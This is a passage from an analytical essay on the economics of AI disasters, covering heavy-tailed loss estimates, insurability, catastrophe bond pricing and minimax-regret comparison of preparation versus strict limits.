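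The AI record is far too short to settle the exponent. Only two of the losses listed earlier exceed $1 billion: the $6.34 billion Binance theft of October 2026 and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Even if both counted as AI disasters, the best estimate from them would be 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.5. Distinguishing an exponent of 1.1 from one of 1.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 160 disasters. The absence of a $100 billion disaster is also weak evidence about the exponent, because with an exponent of 1.1, there is an 88 percent chance that none of the first 20 billion-dollar disasters would be that large.

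More data would help only if the exponent stayed the same, which it may not, because AI systems are changing quickly. Carpenter and colleagues warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

Indirect losses could make the tail heavier. Suppose direct damage has an exponent of 1.5, but the loss multiple doubles whenever damage grows tenfold, perhaps because larger disasters frighten more investors. The total loss would then have an exponent of about 1.15. The tail might therefore be manageable for an insurer that covers only direct damage but not for the economy as a whole.

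Heavy tails also make AI harder to insure. Trout and colleagues point out that if one loss can be larger than all the others together, selling more policies increases an insurer's risk faster than its premiums. Leung and colleagues' conditions for an insurable risk include a limit on the largest possible loss and losses that are independent of one another, and AI may meet neither condition.

### What the price of a catastrophe bond would reveal

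Investors who buy a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, and earn high interest if it doesn't. The interest rate therefore contains information about how likely they think the disaster is. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds of this kind for AI developers. It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times as much again to reward investors for taking an unfamiliar risk:

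2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

It is hard to work backwards from a bond's interest rate to the expected loss. If a bond paid 12 percent and investors wanted the expected loss covered plus five times that amount as a reward, the expected loss would be 2 percent. If they wanted only twice that amount as a reward, it would be 4 percent. Investors would probably want a large reward because an AI disaster would also hurt their shares, so a high interest rate could reflect that concern more than the chance of a disaster.

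The price would also apply only to the event the bond defines. A bond that pays when courts award damages would be accurate but slow. One that pays when an AI system does something measurable would be quick, but the event might do little harm. A bond tied to the whole industry's losses would come closest to measuring a catastrophe, but would give each developer less reason to be careful.

AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds didn't sell, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. Investors might also have misunderstood the terms. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half a percent of a $100 billion disaster. That would be enough to produce a price, which would change quickly as investors learned more, but the price would provide almost no information about lost output.

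### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

The expected loss is very uncertain because estimates of both cost and probability vary widely. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in five years and would cost $140 billion, the expected loss is $1.4 billion. If it has a 20 percent chance, close to the highest figure from the expert panel, and would cost $2.5 trillion, the expected loss is $500 billion. This is *deep uncertainty*, in which experts can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

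A government can still compare policies by looking for one that does reasonably well in every plausible model. One method uses *regret*, the extra cost of a policy compared with the best available policy in the same model. Suppose the government can do nothing. Or it can spend $10 billion on preparation, such as backup suppliers, which cuts the cost of a disaster by 30 percent. Or it can impose strict limits on AI that cost $100 billion and make a disaster 80 percent less likely. These figures are invented, and the table gives the regret in billions of dollars:

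| Policy | 1% chance, $140 billion loss | 10% chance, $140 billion loss | 1% chance, $2.5 trillion loss | 10% chance, $2.5 trillion loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 10 | 6 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Strict limits | 99 | 89 | 80 | 0 | 99 |

Preparation is not the best policy in any of the four models, but its largest regret is about a third that of the other policies. Military planners reason similarly when they build capabilities that would be useful in many different wars. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies this approach to AI. For a $100 billion disaster, such capabilities might include rehearsed switches to a second AI supplier and a quick way to find out which products contain a faulty model.

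The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which models are plausible. Adding a fifth model, with a 20 percent chance of a $2.5 trillion loss, raises the largest regret for preparation to $160 billion. Strict limits then become the safest choice, with a largest regret of $99 billion.
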